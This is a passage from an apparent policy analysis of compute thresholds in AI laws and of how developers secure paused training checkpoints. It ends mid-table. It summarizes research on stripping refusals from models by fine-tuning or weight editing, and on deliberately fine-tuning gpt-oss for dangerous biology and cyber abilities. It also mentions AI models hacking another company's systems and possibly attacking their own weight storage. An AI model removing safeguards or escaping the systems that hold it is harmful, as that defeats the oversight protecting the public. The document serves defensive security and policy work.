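California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum also reads the threshold as cumulative in *California's SB 53*. A "frontier developer" is a person who has trained or begun training a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to pass the threshold.

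The developer in the example intended to use 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so it became a frontier developer on the day the run began. If it pauses at 9 × 10²⁵ and means to resume, it probably still is one. If it abandons the run, it has used too little compute to qualify and no longer intends to use more, so this model no longer makes it a frontier developer. A company that planned from the start to stop at 9 × 10²⁵ would never have become one. Outsiders would struggle to tell these cases apart because the difference lies in the company's plans.

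In all of these cases, the checkpoint itself is not a frontier model. A large frontier developer has to publish a safety framework that covers how it secures unreleased "model weights", but the statute defines a model weight as a parameter in a frontier model. Taken literally, this definition would let a company with several frontier models leave the checkpoint out of its framework, even though 11% more compute would bring the checkpoint to the threshold.

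If the original developer finishes the run, the model is a frontier model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model, and must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue, must also follow its published framework, summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use.

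If a buyer finishes the run, the total still appears to include the original training, so the model would again be a frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on the compute that "the person" has used or intends to use. The buyer has used only 2 × 10²⁵, and the original developer has used 9 × 10²⁵ and doesn't intend to use more. On a literal reading, neither is a frontier developer. A court might instead count the original run toward the buyer's total, because the definition refers back to the rule for adding up compute. Even then, a buyer with less than $500 million in revenue would have to provide only the basic report and the incident reports.

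### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act also uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered only models with computing costs above $100 million, and only developers that had spent that much on training frontier models. It also made anyone who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model responsible for the developer's duties. That clause would not have covered the example, because the stopped checkpoint isn't yet a frontier model when it changes hands. The buyer also would not have met the spending requirement, because it would have spent far less than $100 million.

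Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Congress has not passed a comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three main proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, but not for a checkpoint kept inside the company.

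The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, could do more about stopped checkpoints. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### Cumulative totals and separate limits

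Counting all the training behind a set of weights prevents a developer from avoiding a threshold by splitting one large run into several small ones. But it also means that anyone who fine-tunes a model already above the threshold is training a model above it. Thousands of people may download an open-weight model and train it for an hour, and few of them could carry out the duties of a frontier developer.

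The EU's one-third threshold exempts these people, but it also misses most of the later training that matters. In the four cases compared earlier, the later training used at most 31% of the pretraining compute, so all four would fall below the threshold. A 1% threshold would cover more, but would still be over a thousand times too high to cover the fine-tuning in s1.

The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same amount of data takes more compute on a larger model. It acknowledges that few modifications reach the threshold today. A series of modifiers could also abuse a fractional threshold. If three buyers in turn each add just under a third of the compute already used to train the model, the total rises from 9 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²⁶ without any of them exceeding the threshold. The guidelines don't explain how to treat such a series.

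A law could instead give the duties to whoever pushes the total compute over a threshold, however little they add. That would settle who is responsible for the example model in California. But it would be harsh on someone who crossed the threshold with an ordinary fine-tuning run. They would also have to know the model's training history to realize they had crossed it.

Separate limits on post-training can be applied without knowing that history. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes the strictest ones. This draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress toward AI much smarter than humans. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those above 10²² FLOP. A separate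 limit of 10²³ FLOP would apply to post-training and to any further training of models that existed before the treaty took effect.

Scher and colleagues give a practical reason for the post-training limit. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already used more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them had open weights. Nobody can stop people from using those models, but a treaty could prevent large modifications to them.

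The table applies these limits to the example, assuming that the developer stopped the run before the treaty took effect.

| Further training of the stopped model | FLOP added | Takes the total over California's 10²⁶? | Over the EU's one-third line? | Over the EU line when the original compute is unknown? | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 300 million tokens | 9 × 10²⁰ | No | No | No | Allowed without approval |
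| Fine-tuning on 63 billion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | No | No | No | Banned |
| A large post-training run | 10²⁴ | No | No | No | Banned |
| Learning-rate decay over 1.2 trillion tokens | 3.6 × 10²⁴ | No | No | Yes | Banned |
| The remaining pretraining | 2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No | Yes | Banned |

Even the treaty would allow the smallest run, because its approval threshold of 10²² FLOP is enough to fine-tune this model on 3.3 billion tokens. If training on a few hundred million tokens would give the checkpoint a dangerous ability, no limit in the table would prevent it. The limits also apply to each run separately, so the treaty would need a rule for adding up the compute of several small runs on the same weights.

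The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues combines compute limits with other controls. For runs that need approval, governments would hand over the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to agree in writing. The coalition's technical body could demand checkpoints during training and pause a run that showed worrying capabilities. Groups of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in monitored facilities. The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general AI.

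These measures have serious drawbacks. Scher and colleagues concede that the world would give up useful AI capabilities, that inspections could leak sensitive information, and that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They also acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for such a treaty.

### Duties that follow the weights

A law can also transfer duties along with the model, as the EU's rules partly do. A developer that sells the stopped checkpoint to a company in the EU places it on the market and so becomes its provider. If the sale happens elsewhere and the buyer builds the model into a product for the EU, the developer is still the provider unless it clearly excluded the EU market, in which case the duties fall on the buyer.

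A stronger rule would make the seller hand over a record of the model's training, including the total compute and the results of any tests after fine-tuning. A buyer's duties would then no longer depend on what it happened to know. Companies would object, since many treat this information as a trade secret. A small buyer might also lack the staff or the original training data to assess the model properly. When anyone can download the weights, nobody knows who all the holders are, so most of the responsibility has to fall on the developer before release.

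### Distillation and synthetic data

Training can transfer what one model has learned to another without copying the first model's weights. In distillation, a developer trains a smaller "student" model on answers or other text produced by a large "teacher" model. The student can learn a good deal from the teacher with far less compute.

Under the EU guidelines, developers count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including data they later discard, but they don't have to count the compute used to train the teacher, the model that generated it. Suppose the stopped 500-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens, which takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. Somebody then trains a 50-billion-parameter student on 10 trillion tokens, including that trillion, which takes another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The student's total is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than half the EU threshold, although it learned from a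 model trained with 9 × 10²⁵. If the original developer made the student, the Commission might treat the two as one model, because it defines a model's lifecycle broadly.

Counting the teacher's training in full would close this gap, but a rule that did this for every model whose text appears in the training data would put almost any new model over the threshold, because AI-written text is common online. The guidelines leave out publicly available synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

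The 2025 version of New York's act had a narrower rule that covered a student model distilled from a frontier model if the student's computing cost more than $5 million. The student in the example would cost about $5.6 million at $2 per chip-hour, but its teacher was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the rule would not have applied. California's definition of a frontier model has no rule on distillation or synthetic data.

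### Triggers based on ability

Legislators could avoid most of these counting problems by basing duties on what a model can do. In principle, the EU's systemic-risk class depends on a model's capabilities, and compute only creates a presumption that the model belongs in the class. A developer can try to rebut the presumption with test results or forecasts showing that its model doesn't match the most advanced ones. It can't rely on safeguards it has added or plans to add to rebut it.

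This comparison with the most advanced models is a poor standard for a stored checkpoint. As other models improve, the checkpoint falls further behind, which strengthens its developer's case for removing it from the class. Yet it is still as close to a dangerous ability as before, and better training methods make it cheaper to finish. If the Commission agrees to remove it, the developer must notify the Commission again after any substantial change in the facts, which would presumably include resuming the run.

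A fixed list of dangerous abilities would avoid that problem. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer calls for mandatory federal rules based on capabilities (Lehane, 2026). But such rules depend on tests that regulators and companies accept. The Institute for Security and Technology, in its analysis of a framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating even cyber capability or the ability to help with biological weapons. The framework also leaves "severe risk" undefined, although several of its main requirements depend on that term.

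Two proposed checks on AI models are tied to release, so neither would apply to a checkpoint that the developer never releases, even if someone later steals it and finishes training it. OpenAI's framework would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, evaluate models before release. The center could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the center missed its deadline. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing.

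A test of ability also has to specify how much further training the evaluators try. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing practice of asking what someone with given resources could get a model to do within a given time. A law could turn that into a standard, for instance by requiring the developer to show that a team with $1 million and six months could not bring the checkpoint over a stated threshold. The test would be expensive and its results open to dispute, and the developer would have to repeat it as training methods improved. But it would directly address the risk that remains after a training run stops.

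### Whether compute still works as a first filter

The best-known evidence against compute thresholds is GPT-5. It was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but was better at many useful tasks, including coding, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). OpenAI had focused on post-training a smaller model. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training methods could cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training achieve the performance that previously required $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. A threshold set between these totals would cover only the more expensive model, even though both perform equally well.

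In September 2025, a year before GPT-6 came out, Epoch AI expected this to be temporary. It argued that post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, so GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. By Kaplan's figures, most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If those figures include all of the training, California's definition doesn't cover these models.

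Caputo anticipated this problem in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (January 2025), arguing that most laws on advanced AI assumed that larger pretraining runs would remain the main source of progress. The recent fall in pretraining loss counts against his suspicion that pretraining was reaching its limits, but his concern about other sources of progress still holds. Goemans and colleagues give more recent examples, including a model with 4 billion parameters that performed about as well as larger reasoning models by using extra compute to answer, which a limit on training compute would not count.

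A fixed threshold also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, training a new model as capable as the stopped checkpoint would take only 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. After that, the compute needed would fall below even the EU's threshold.

The argument for keeping compute thresholds is that no other measure is available so early. A developer can estimate a run's compute with one multiplication before it begins, and regulators can check the estimate against the chips used. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities but settle for compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training. Thresholds also spare small companies from regulation, which Caputo considers a strength of the older approach and wants new rules to preserve.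 Goemans and colleagues likewise want to add to rules on models rather than replace them.

A compute threshold set well below the frontier can keep covering the leading models even when their training compute stops growing. GPT-4 was already above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, according to Caputo, and Epoch AI found that most leading models of the next two and a half years used less than three times as much compute as GPT-4. California's threshold is close enough to the frontier to miss some of these models. The legislature expected to revisit it, and the law has the state's Department of Technology advise on updating the law's scope.

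A low threshold is easier to justify if crossing it brings only light duties, such as notifying a regulator and testing the model after fine-tuning. The test results could then determine which models need tighter security and limits on release. These duties would have applied to the stopped model in the example early in its first training run, long before anyone decided to stop training it or to sell it.

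## Protecting the weights of intermediate checkpoints

Whatever the law requires of a stopped model, its developer still has to protect the weights from theft. Companies usually base the level of protection on the model's results in dangerous-capability tests. Eleven of the twelve company policies that METR surveyed cover the security of weights, and they call for stronger security as a model approaches a capability threshold.

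Basing security on a model's current test scores suits a model that people can reach only through its developer's service, where they get roughly the abilities it has today. But a thief who has the weights can train them further. Suppose one copy of a 500-billion-parameter model scores just over a threshold, another scores just under it, and a $1,250 fine-tuning run would close the gap. To a thief with the right data, the second copy is worth about $1,250 less than the first, while training an equivalent model from scratch would cost $153 million. A rule based on scores could still put the first copy on an isolated system and leave the second where hundreds of researchers can copy it.

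### RAND's security levels

Most discussions of weight security use a scale from RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) according to which attackers each level is likely to stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
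| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in their routine operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The same agencies, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

RAND thought that no company could reach SL5 at the time, and that getting there would probably take help from governments' own security agencies.

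Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that defending against the most capable attackers would take years and require far more than leading laboratories were doing. They want such defenses in place before AI agents can quickly improve themselves to catastrophic abilities with little human help, partly because a leaked system can keep getting more capable after the leak. This concern also applies to a near-threshold checkpoint.

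The companies treat the higher security levels as standards for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly equal to SL4 for models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological or chemical weapons, and for models that automate research, but Anthropic does not commit to following that recommendation unilaterally. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends level 4 only for models that can fully automate the work of the company's AI research teams, and says the whole field would have to adopt it.

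A stated security level also gives little information about the actual controls. Google DeepMind aligns its levels with RAND's goals, not with RAND's lists of measures, and RAND did not intend those lists as a compliance standard.

RAND's attacker budgets cover only the theft, but whoever steals an unfinished model must also pay to finish it. A ten-person gang with $1 million could afford a cheap fine-tuning run but not $28 million of pretraining, though it could sell the file to someone who could. A state agency could afford either. When finishing the model is expensive, the remaining attackers are therefore those that only SL4 or SL5 would stop. When it is cheap, weaker attackers matter too, and SL3 should stop most of them.

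### When the companies' duties begin

Anthropic's main security commitment is to maintain its ASL-3 protections, safeguards against theft and misuse that it introduced in May 2025. They apply to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. The protections are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or employees working for a foreign state. According to the policy's changelog, Anthropic excluded both groups because the main danger was many people using an unguarded model, and a jailbreak was more likely to cause that than a theft. That argument is weaker for a pretraining checkpoint, which has no safeguards to break, so a single leak could give everyone an unguarded model.

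In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic promised to train dangerous models only with adequate security. It has since largely replaced that promise with Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. These must cover the models it has released and the riskiest ones it uses internally. A stored checkpoint is neither released nor used internally, so Anthropic could leave it out.

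Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High threshold needs strong security controls even during development. OpenAI also requires additional safeguards for any model it forecasts will reach the Critical threshold. This second rule is useful for a stopped checkpoint because it depends on the capabilities the model may gain. However, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique, points out that OpenAI had not yet specified its response to Critical models.

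Two other provisions could leave a near-threshold checkpoint underprotected. OpenAI matches its testing to the access it expects outsiders to have, and gives the example of fine-tuning a model before releasing its weights. But a thief can fine-tune a model that OpenAI never meant to release. Under the framework, OpenAI also presumes that a model fine-tuned from one below the High threshold needs no new safeguards, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in ability. When the original model is close to the threshold, it would be safer to presume that the fine-tuned version does need them.

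Astra, the model that eventually reached the Critical threshold, shows how late a test can trigger protection. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, reported that tests from the previous few days could not rule out that level. OpenAI then began strengthening the encryption and protection of its weights. On August 18, it still had many Astra workloads on hold until it could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. The company was right to act before it was certain, but any copies of the weights from before August had already been kept under weaker controls.

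OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with European and Californian law, lists some protections that don't depend on a test score. For unreleased weights, these include encryption in storage and in transit, continuous monitoring, detailed logs, and approval by more than one person. OpenAI also screens staff and watches for unusual activity by insiders.

Google DeepMind requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment. It may test checkpoints earlier, and its alert thresholds are meant to provide some warning. But if an assessment finds that a model has reached none of the company's capability levels, Google DeepMind considers the risk of developing it further and deploying it acceptable, because the model "should not possess the capabilities required" for serious harm. Taken literally, this reasoning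 doesn't account for capabilities that a thief could add to a stolen model.

Google DeepMind recommends an intermediate "level 2+" for models that reach its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation. This level adds measures such as insider-risk teams, background checks and round-the-clock incident response to RAND's SL2. For weapons, the company reasons that the people the model would help most are unlikely to be able to carry out a difficult theft. Google DeepMind (2025) says that it also applies security measures before a model reaches a threshold, as part of normal development, but outsiders cannot verify how strong those measures are. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis published on Substack, welcomes level 2+ but criticizes how much the framework relies on the company's own judgment.

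### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to covering a checkpoint throughout its existence. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to keeping a model with systemic risk adequately secure throughout its lifecycle, until they publish the weights or securely delete them. They also have to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outside groups not backed by a state, taking into account the model's current and expected abilities.

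A developer could still give a stopped model weak protection. The code lets signatories phase in security measures as a model becomes more capable, so a low test score could justify a delay. It also exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. A checkpoint might qualify for this exemption only because it has had no post-training, then overtake the open model after a few hours of fine-tuning. A fair comparison would give both models the same further training first.

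| Policy | What brings stronger weight security | A stored checkpoint that tests just below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Mainly the ability to help with weapons or automate research | No specific duty |
| OpenAI | Reaching High, or a forecast of reaching Critical | Extra protection only if the forecast is Critical |
| Google DeepMind | Reaching a capability level, with earlier alerts | Acceptable risk, with ordinary security |
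| EU code | Current and expected ability, along the entire lifecycle | Covered, but the developer may phase in measures |

All three companies may guard their unreleased models better than these policies require, but the policies don't oblige them to protect a checkpoint according to how easily someone could give it the dangerous capability.

### What a training run leaves behind

A developer can't protect files it has lost track of, and a large training run produces many. The 500-billion-parameter model's run used 62.5 million chip-hours before it stopped, or 26 days on 100,000 chips. Saving the full training state every hour, to limit the work lost in a hardware failure, would produce 625 checkpoints. Developers normally overwrite most of these. If the developer kept one checkpoint for every trillion tokens, it would have 30 to protect, or 60 copies if it backed up each one.

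The weights alone take about 1 terabyte (TB) per checkpoint and the full training state about 7, in a common setup:

| Part of the saved state | Bytes per parameter | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, as used to run the model | 2 | 1 TB |
| More precise copy of the weights | 4 | 2 TB |
| Running average of recent gradients, m | 4 | 2 TB |
| Running average of squared gradients, v | 4 | 2 TB |
| Total | 14 | 7 TB |

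A gradient, g, indicates which way a weight should move to reduce the loss. At every step, the training program updates two averages for each weight:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

It then moves the weight by an amount proportional to m/√v, so a weight whose gradients have been large or erratic moves more cautiously.

Without these averages, a thief can't resume the run exactly where it stopped, but can build new averages by training. Each step multiplies the influence of the old v by β₂. With β₂ at 0.95, a common choice for language models, less than 1% of that influence remains after 90 steps. If each step uses 16 million tokens, those 90 steps cost about $6,000 at $2 per chip-hour, and the model keeps learning during them. With β₂ at 0.999, the same process takes about 4,600 steps and costs $307,000. Both costs are small compared with the $28 million needed to finish pretraining,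 so a developer shouldn't treat a weights-only file as much safer than the full 7 TB checkpoint.

The developer's training data, graders and experienced staff are harder for a thief to replace. Fine-tuning data for the dangerous subject may be the most valuable item, since it accounted for $200,000 of the $325,000 project cost in the earlier estimate. An evaluation team may have gathered this kind of data for its tests. If the team stores the data with the checkpoint, a thief could steal both in one break-in.

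Evaluators also create new files when they fine-tune copies of a checkpoint to see how close it is to the threshold. These copies are closer to the threshold than the original, and one may have crossed it. The inventory should include them, along with helpful-only versions and averages of recent checkpoints. Each entry should give the location of every copy, who can open it, and which checkpoint it came from. The EU code already calls for signatories to record every device and location that holds a model's unreleased weights.

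### Classifying by completion cost

The developer can then sort the checkpoints by the lowest credible cost of taking each one over the threshold. When estimating this cost, the developer should assume that the thief already has the necessary data and skill, unless there is good reason to think otherwise. The dollar limits in this scheme are illustrative.

| Lowest credible completion cost | Who could finish it | Protection |
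|---|---|---|
| Under $1 million | A small, skilled group | The same as for a model over the threshold |
| $1 million to $30 million | Companies, rich criminal groups and states | The same for stored copies, with logged access for research |
| Over $30 million | Large companies and states | The developer's normal security for unreleased models |

The stopped 500-billion-parameter model belongs in the top class if a modest amount of fine-tuning would give it the dangerous capability, even if it fails every test today. If tests show that it needs the rest of its pretraining, it belongs in the middle class. Under the same assumption, finishing the planned run would cost $70 million from the checkpoint at 20 trillion tokens and $111 million from the one at 10 trillion, so both would be in the bottom class.

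Ranking checkpoints by their current scores can put them in the wrong order of risk. One saved at the end of mid-training may fail a cyberattack test because it can't use the tools, but still have all the easy gains from RL ahead of it. A later checkpoint may score higher but have little left to gain without much more training. If both are below the threshold, the lower-scoring one could need less training to cross it.

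Completion cost doesn't measure how much harm the finished model could do. A developer would reasonably guard a checkpoint near a pandemic-related threshold more closely than one with the same completion cost in a less dangerous field. The developer should also account for a state that wants the model for general research and doesn't care about the threshold. Stealing even a bottom-class checkpoint could save that state tens of millions of dollars and months of work.

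### Limiting copies and access

Each extra copy gives attackers another chance. If every copy has the same independent yearly chance p of leaking, the chance that at least one of n copies leaks is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each copy of the weights has a 0.2% chance of being stolen in a given year, the yearly risk of a theft is 0.6% with three copies and 11% with 60. The 11% figure is probably too high, because it assumes the copies are independent and one intrusion may reach several of them. Even so, reducing the number of copies is among the cheapest protections.

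Researchers often don't need their own copy of the weights, because they can send their code to run where the weights are stored. The system holding the weights can then limit how fast data can leave it. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer at 1 gigabit per second but nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives the security team time to notice a theft. The limit has to take compression into account, since a copy stored at a quarter of the precision would take little more than two days at the slower rate. Anthropic included limits of this sort in its ASL-3 protections.

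After its models broke into another company's systems, OpenAI rebuilt much of its research environment. It removed shared services that might be vulnerable, cut back standing access rights, and designed its networks so that one compromised program could not reach the internet or other internal networks by itself. Such measures also protect against the model itself, because a running copy with strong hacking skills might attack the systems that hold its weights.

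Encryption protects the files but not what staff know about them. Details of a paused model's training methods, test results and plans could make it cheaper for a thief to finish training a stolen checkpoint, so meetings and documents that cover these details need protecting too.

The developer should also keep the checkpoint inventory off its ordinary business systems. A thief could use it to find the files closest to a dangerous capability and the people who can open them, so it needs the same protection as the top class.

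### Keeping, sealing or deleting

Storage costs give a developer little reason to delete checkpoints. A full 7-TB checkpoint costs $140 a month to store at a typical cloud price of about two cents per gigabyte. Checkpoints will accumulate unless someone has to justify keeping each one.

Deletion makes the most sense for a checkpoint that would be useful to a thief but is close to another one the developer is keeping. In experiments by Sun and Dredze, the gains from fine-tuning stopped growing after about 57% of pretraining. If this model behaved the same way, about ten of its 30 saved checkpoints would be almost equally good starting points for fine-tuning. Deleting nine of them wouldn't make the tenth safer, but the developer would have far fewer files to guard. If it later needed a deleted checkpoint, it could train a close substitute from one saved a trillion tokens earlier for about $4.2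 million.

The fine-tuned copies from capability tests are even better candidates for deletion. Evaluators who have recorded the results and the method can usually recreate such a copy for far less than it would cost to protect it for years. Before deleting a copy, the developer should check that no regulator or incident investigation needs it. Deletion must include backups and copies held by outside testers. If every copy was encrypted, the developer can make them unreadable by destroying all the keys, but nobody can prove that a secret copy doesn't exist elsewhere.

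A checkpoint that the developer may need, but not soon, can be sealed: encrypted, taken offline, and locked with a key divided among several people. Suppose any three of five custodians can open it. If each has an independent chance q of being compromised, the chance that an attacker gains at least three shares is

P = 10q³(1 − q)² + 5q⁴(1 − q) + q⁵

With q at 5%, this comes to about 0.1%, compared with 5% if one person held the whole key. The key can also still be recovered if any two shares are lost. The arrangement gives much less protection if all five custodians work in the same team or keep their shares on the same kind of device.

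### Custody during a pause

A paused model is often still in use. While its largest RL run was on hold in August 2026, OpenAI continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and prioritized safety work as it moved to more secure systems. The pause therefore created new uses for the weights while the company was deciding how dangerous they were.

Someone other than the head of the training team should have custody of the checkpoint from the first day of a pause, because the head of the team has the strongest reasons to resume. The custodian would stop routine copying, approve each new use, and keep a record of every fine-tuned version. Holding the optimizer state and the run's place in the data separately would prevent the training team from quietly resuming the original run, though it would do little to stop a thief.

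The developer should also decide in advance what must happen before training restarts. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. For a paused model, that documentation could include the custodian's list of copies and the latest estimate of the completion cost. If the developer abandons the run, the custodian's last task is to have the checkpoint sealed or deleted.

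### Reviewing the class

A checkpoint can move into a higher class without anyone touching it, because better methods make it cheaper to finish. If the cost falls by a factor r each year, the time until a cost C reaches a class limit B is

t = ln(C / B) / ln r

The large post-training run in the earlier example cost $1.4 million. At r = 2, that cost would fall below the $1 million limit in about six months. The remaining pretraining costs $28 million, which would take nearly five years to fall below the limit, or three at r = 3. A developer that intends to keep a file for three years should therefore classify it by what it will cost to finish in three years. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety measures they recommend take more than two years to prepare, so a developer that starts preparing only when a checkpoint changes class could leave it exposed for a long time.

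Some events call for an immediate review, such as a new fine-tuning method, the publication of a dataset on the dangerous subject, or the theft of training code. A review can also lower a checkpoint's class, because guarding it achieves little once anyone can download an equally capable model that is just as easy to train the rest of the way to the dangerous capability.

### The cost of guarding too much

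Strict security slows research, including research on safety. OpenAI reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing its training environments, and estimates that monitoring its models takes about 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors. Google DeepMind recommends security no higher than level 2+ for models with dangerous cyber abilities, partly because stronger security would hold back innovation.

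Intermediate checkpoints are also valuable for research. Much of the evidence on how abilities develop came from researchers who downloaded checkpoints from throughout a run and trained them further. If companies had treated all those checkpoints as dangerous, nobody outside them would know how well fine-tuning predicts a later jump in ability. People who estimate completion costs need access to near-threshold checkpoints for the same reason.

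Treating every checkpoint as dangerous could weaken security. A team that guards hundreds of files to the highest standard has less time for the few that matter, and researchers who wait days for approval have a reason to keep unofficial copies. Most early checkpoints are also less capable than models anyone can download, and would take almost a full training run to finish.

Classification by completion cost relies on estimates that may be wrong by a factor of ten or more. A developer can allow for that by starting late checkpoints in the top class and moving them down once fine-tuning tests justify it. Early checkpoints can stay under normal security unless a test justifies moving them up. In the example run, about ten of the 30 saved checkpoints would start under the strictest rules, and fewer would remain there once the developer had deleted the ones it didn't need.

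## Deciding whether to release the weights

A developer that stores a checkpoint can guard it more closely, seal it or delete it as the completion cost falls. A developer that publishes the weights gives up all of these options. Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they release the weights. Nobody can withdraw the published file, and anyone who has a copy can apply any later improvement in training methods to it.

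If the model tests below a capability threshold, its developer needs to find out four more things before publishing it:

1. What the model can do once someone removes its training to refuse.
2. How far a well-funded attacker could raise its dangerous abilities with further training.
3. How much the release would add to what people can already do with models they can download.
4. How quickly the completion cost is likely to fall after the release.

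### What refusals hide

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured how much dangerous ability refusals conceal. They took Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters and removed the safeguards in two ways. One was fine-tuning, in some cases on only 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. The other needed no training and edited the weights to remove a pattern of activity linked to refusing. They scored each model by

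effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of WMDP questions the model gets right, and compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests it answers. The safety gap is how much this score rises when the safeguards are gone.

On the biology questions, accuracy rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy but raised compliance from under 5% for most of the guarded models to as much as 95%. At 95% compliance, the smallest model would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81, while most guarded models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so the gap between guarded and unguarded models widened as the models grew. The Qwen models showed the same pattern. An evaluator who tested only the guarded versions would have seen almost no difference between a model with 1 billion parameters and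 one with 405 billion.

The score understates how much the larger models know, because guessing gives 25% accuracy. The smallest Llama model was about 40% of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the largest was about 80%. But the score may overstate the danger, since a model that does well on harmless multiple-choice questions could answer dangerous requests poorly. Dombrowski and colleagues tested only two model families, both with fairly simple safeguards.

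Fine-tuning lowered the quality of the models' answers to harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, but editing the weights hardly affected their quality. An evaluator who tries only fine-tuning could mistake the damage it causes for a lack of ability in the model.

Fifty-one examples can teach a model to comply but are too few to teach it much virology. The safety gap therefore measures suppressed ability and captures little of the model's latent ability, so it is only a minimum for what people could do with a near-threshold model after its release.

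### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI also tried to give gpt-oss-120b dangerous capabilities before publishing its weights in August 2025. The model has 117 billion parameters, uses 5.1 billion of them for each token, and fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned a near-final checkpoint to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

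OpenAI's researchers imagined an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good RL software, the ability to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to train a model like gpt-oss-120b from scratch. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training that model took 2.1 million H100-hours. At $2 an hour, $1 million would buy another 500,000 hours, almost a quarter of the original amount.

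Wallace and colleagues first used RL to reward the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser while answering questions from existing datasets. They added laboratory protocols in which OpenAI's o3 had planted errors, because the model lagged furthest behind experts at finding such errors. They compared the resulting model with o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

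| Biology test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
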